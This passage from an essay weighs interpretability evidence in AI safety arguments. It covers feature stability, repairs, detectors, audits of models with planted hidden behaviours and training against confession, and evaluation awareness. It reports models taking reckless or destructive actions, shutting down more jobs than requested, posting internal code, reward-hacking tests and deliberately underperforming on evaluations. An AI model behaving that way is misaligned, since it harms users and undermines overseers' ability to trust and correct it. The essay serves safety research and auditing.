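They first showed that rewording a sentence can change the features an auditor would read. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the most active features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. Across nine combinations of model and method, the top 20 features before and after a one-word synonym replacement had an overlap of 0.27 to 0.70 in the worst layer. An overlap of 0.27 means only eight or nine of the 20 features stayed the same. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38.

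The change in features may have been appropriate, since GPT-2's own prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either, because an autoencoder that always activated the same harmless features would be stable whatever the model did. Ladner and Althoff therefore used verification software to prove a limit, δ, on the difference between the model's activations and their reconstruction for every input in a region around a sentence.

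In GPT-2, δ was below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1 but rose in later layers, where the researchers think it may be too high for meaningful interpretation. The largest differences found by searching also rose, so the software's conservative estimates weren't the only cause. Retraining an autoencoder for layer 6 with verification in mind reduced its proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to remain active. The software can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so it provides no guarantee about how the omitted parts could affect the final output.

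### Researchers have repaired the cause of a failure

1. On certain inputs, the network gave the wrong output y because of a mechanism C.
2. The repair changes C.
3. The repaired network gives the intended output on those inputs and on similar new ones.
4. The repair hasn't made the network worse elsewhere.

An explanation used to diagnose a particular failure can be poor in general as long as it reproduces that failure. If it gives the right answer where the network gives a wrong one, it can't show what caused the error. For example, the published circuit for indirect object identification doesn't reproduce most of GPT-2's errors, so it is of little use for diagnosing them.

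Zhang and colleagues could correct many of these errors by changing information about the object, but only after restoring the missing heads. The correction applied to the extended circuit. In the full GPT-2 network, parts outside the circuit might bring the errors back, so researchers have to test a repair there.

Some diagnoses can be made without access to the network's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) introduces a system that finds unexpected behaviour and tests explanations of it by editing the prompt. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. It gave the range for the inputs 10 and 2 as 2 to 9, when the code gives 2 to 11. After the system renamed the parameters to a and b, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 replies, so Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

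That explanation is faithful to the model because it predicts when Gemma will make the mistake. It doesn't describe the internal computation. Renaming the parameters avoids the problem without fixing Gemma. If developers retrained Gemma on this example, it might memorise the answer. They can use the diagnosis to choose other functions to test, such as ones with parameters called "upper" and "lower".

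The last two premises also require the intended function h. Without it, nobody could distinguish a repair from any other change in behaviour.

### A readable surrogate replaces the network

1. The surrogate will make the decisions, and the network will no longer be in use.
2. The surrogate gives the intended answer often enough on the inputs it will meet.
3. People have read its rules and found them acceptable.

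This is Zhou's first goal, in which the network is only a tool for building something accurate and readable. None of the argument's premises concern fidelity to the network. TREPAN's heart-disease tree copied most of its network's mistakes, which is useful for studying the network but a disadvantage if the tree is meant to replace it.

Fidelity matters again if the evidence for safety comes from tests of the original network. Suppose a hospital tried a network on 10,000 patients and it missed no urgent cases. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 99% of them gives a different answer for 100 patients, some of whom may be urgent cases. The hospital would need to check those patients before applying the trial result to the surrogate. It could instead test the surrogate directly, and then the agreement rate wouldn't matter.

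### A detector catches bad behaviour

1. In tests, the detector flagged most bad behaviour and raised few false alarms.
2. The cases it will meet are like the test cases.
3. Someone can act on its warnings in time.

If the cases are alike, measured accuracy may be enough, even if nobody knows how the detector works. But the test still has to include good and bad behaviour in realistic proportions. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the data leaks in the earlier example and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages. In a million messages, it catches 99 of the 100 leaks but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 warning in 100 is real.

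If a detector catches all of 100 test cases, we can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 3% of cases drawn from the same source. The result guarantees nothing about other cases, such as those involving a new version of the model or a kind of deception that the testers didn't think of.

To rely on a deception detector in cases unlike those it was tested on, developers need a claim about the model, for example that the detector responds to an internal state that is present whenever the model deceives someone. Accuracy on the original cases can't establish this. Jayabahu's truth probe worked on honest answers but failed on prompts where the model had learned to lie. Better evidence would come from testing the detector on cases where the cues it might be using occur separately, and from changing the supposed internal state and checking what the model then does.

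### Stating what was intended

Unwanted behaviour is a kind of model error, so identifying it requires both the model's output M(x) and the correct output h(x). When several outputs are acceptable, the behaviour is unwanted if M(x) is not one of them.

Someone who studies an explanation E instead of the model M looks for unwanted behaviour by searching for inputs where E(x) ≠ h(x). This search finds every unwanted case if E matches M, but it finds none if researchers chose E because it matches h, however badly the model behaves. A task-faithful explanation therefore can't show that unwanted behaviour is absent.

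A perfectly model-faithful explanation isn't enough either. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that invented a file name for a tool call because the developer had instructed it to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. This explanation doesn't determine whether the behavior counts as obedience or as a failure. Someone still has to decide whether the developer's instruction should override the user's need to know.

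### Audits of models with planted behaviour

To test methods for finding unwanted behaviour, researchers train models to have a known flaw and ask auditors to find it. These models are called model organisms. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted the behaviour in each model using either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. The investigator succeeded if another language model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour.

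With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a program that generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised success to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. On the models easiest to audit, five interpretability tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

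A tool can also find relevant evidence without helping the investigator. Sparse autoencoders raised detection of one model's opposition to AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. For a model that wrote code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem, they found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator didn't work out what the features meant.

The score in Sheshadri and colleagues' audit measures agreement with the trainers' description of the planted behaviour. This is close to model faithfulness, because the researchers checked that every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. But the models may also have kept quirks from the original, and an investigator who found a real quirk more harmful than the planted behaviour would get no credit for it. The benchmarks for graph networks had the same problem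 when their designers took their own pattern to be the network's reason.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) scored agreement with the model directly. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that used one to four of ten listed facts. For example, a model might violate a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and others had no training in explaining it. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and then predicted others.

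When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When explanations were absent or false, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that reads predictions from intermediate layers gave no reliable benefit. The researchers suggest that these tools mostly showed which facts were in the prompt, while gradients showed which of those facts affected the decision.

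Zhong and colleagues also measured agreement with the planted rule by scoring whether the agent named the facts in it. The two standards can't differ much here, because the researchers kept only models that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. A rare departure from the rule, like the data leak, would hardly affect either score.

Karvonen and colleagues tested models without planting any behaviour in them. Their predictor judged whether a particular edit to a prompt would change how often a model behaved in a certain way. They checked its answers by making the edit, so the test measures model faithfulness on mistakes as well as successes. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders gave no improvement over reading the conversation for either model in the main test. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and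 the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

The results of these three studies differ somewhat, partly because planted behaviour can be unusually easy to read. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted the same behaviours at matched strength using several training methods, and interpretability tools were still much better at finding them with some methods than with others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that, in models with planted medical biases, conversation-based audits succeeded more often when a model tended to state its bias (a correlation of 0.79). An audit's success rate therefore depends on the planted model as well as the auditing tool.

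### Interpretability in system cards and risk reports

Developers now include interpretability results in system cards, their published reports on testing new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The card's interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". This claim concerns the model's internal state during those actions, so it needs model-faithful evidence from the same episodes. Whether the actions were wrong is a separate judgement about what users and Anthropic wanted.

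The card also reports a measurement of whether the model represents a situation as a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the same kind of measurement for a later model, Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test conversation, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of awareness were connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

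The 43% is meant to describe the model, but it depends on a judge's reading of the internal evidence. It doesn't show how the model would have behaved without the awareness. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the size or even the direction of that effect. Anthropic came closer to testing it in experiments reported in the Mythos 5 card, which suppressed the relevant internal representations. For example, steering the model away from thoughts about being graded changed how it communicated in coding tasks. Such interventions test a causal claim about the model, although they can also work through a signal the model doesn't normally use.

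The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes similar evidence from early versions of another model. One version shut down more jobs than a user had asked it to, and another posted internal code publicly. Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment and manipulation in some such episodes. This evidence comes from the failures themselves, so it avoids the weakness of averaging over mostly good behaviour. To support the repair argument, researchers would also have to show that these features caused the actions.

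Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the structure of a safety case. It claims, among other things, that severe misalignment present in most situations is very unlikely, that the expected harm from misalignment limited to particular contexts is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in either case. These claims are weaker than "no mechanism produces harmful behaviour", and Anthropic supports them partly with its experience of earlier models, its training methods and its alignment tests. Anthropic also lists two limitations that resemble the rare-failure example. The model may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and misalignment in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

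Outsiders can rarely check such evidence. Cywiński and colleagues noted in October 2025 that external auditors could generally send prompts to unreleased models and read the replies, but couldn't examine their internals.

### Objections

Some of a model's errors may be noise, and an explanation of average performance can reasonably leave them out. But a data leak harms the customer whatever its cause. If leaks are random, a faithful explanation can include the statement that the model "leaks at random on 1 message in 10,000". This can be tested by checking whether the leaks are spread evenly over all kinds of message, as they should be if they are random. In the earlier example, they would all involve one phrase, and dismissing them as noise would mean missing an obvious repair.

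Random errors are a more serious problem for proofs, which must assume the worst about anything unexplained. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. Such estimates could cover larger models, but they would suit an argument about average accuracy better than one about a rare failure that an attacker can trigger.

No readable explanation can match a large network completely, but only the argument that no mechanism produces harm requires anything close to a complete account. A proof of accuracy can count unexplained inputs as failures and still give a useful guarantee, as the cubic proof did. A repair requires a faithful account of one failure, and a surrogate that replaces the network requires no account of the network's behaviour. If researchers can't limit what their explanation leaves out, they can still report that they found no harmful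 mechanism in the parts they examined. This weaker conclusion should carry less weight in a decision to release a model.

The strongest challenge to interpretability evidence is that testing behaviour may be enough. Testing is usually enough to measure accuracy on a known distribution. Running one of Gross and colleagues' networks on 10,000 random sequences would typically estimate its 99.92% accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points. That estimate is far more informative than a guarantee of 95.31%, though not quite as certain. Testing is also enough for a surrogate that replaces its network, and for a detector used only on familiar cases. In the audits, methods that used only prompts and replies often did better than methods that used the model's internals.

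A different weakness of behavioural tests is that their results may not hold outside the test. If 29,956 random messages produce no leak, the tester can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below 1 in 10,000, but only for messages from the same source. A user may write something that no tester tried, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in use. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a study in which auditors working only from prompts and replies failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. An account of the model's internals could help in these situations if it remained faithful on inputs outside the test. These audits haven't yet shown that their interpretability tools can reliably provide such an account, so for now a safety argument has to rely mainly on behavioural tests and on safeguards that work even if the model fails.
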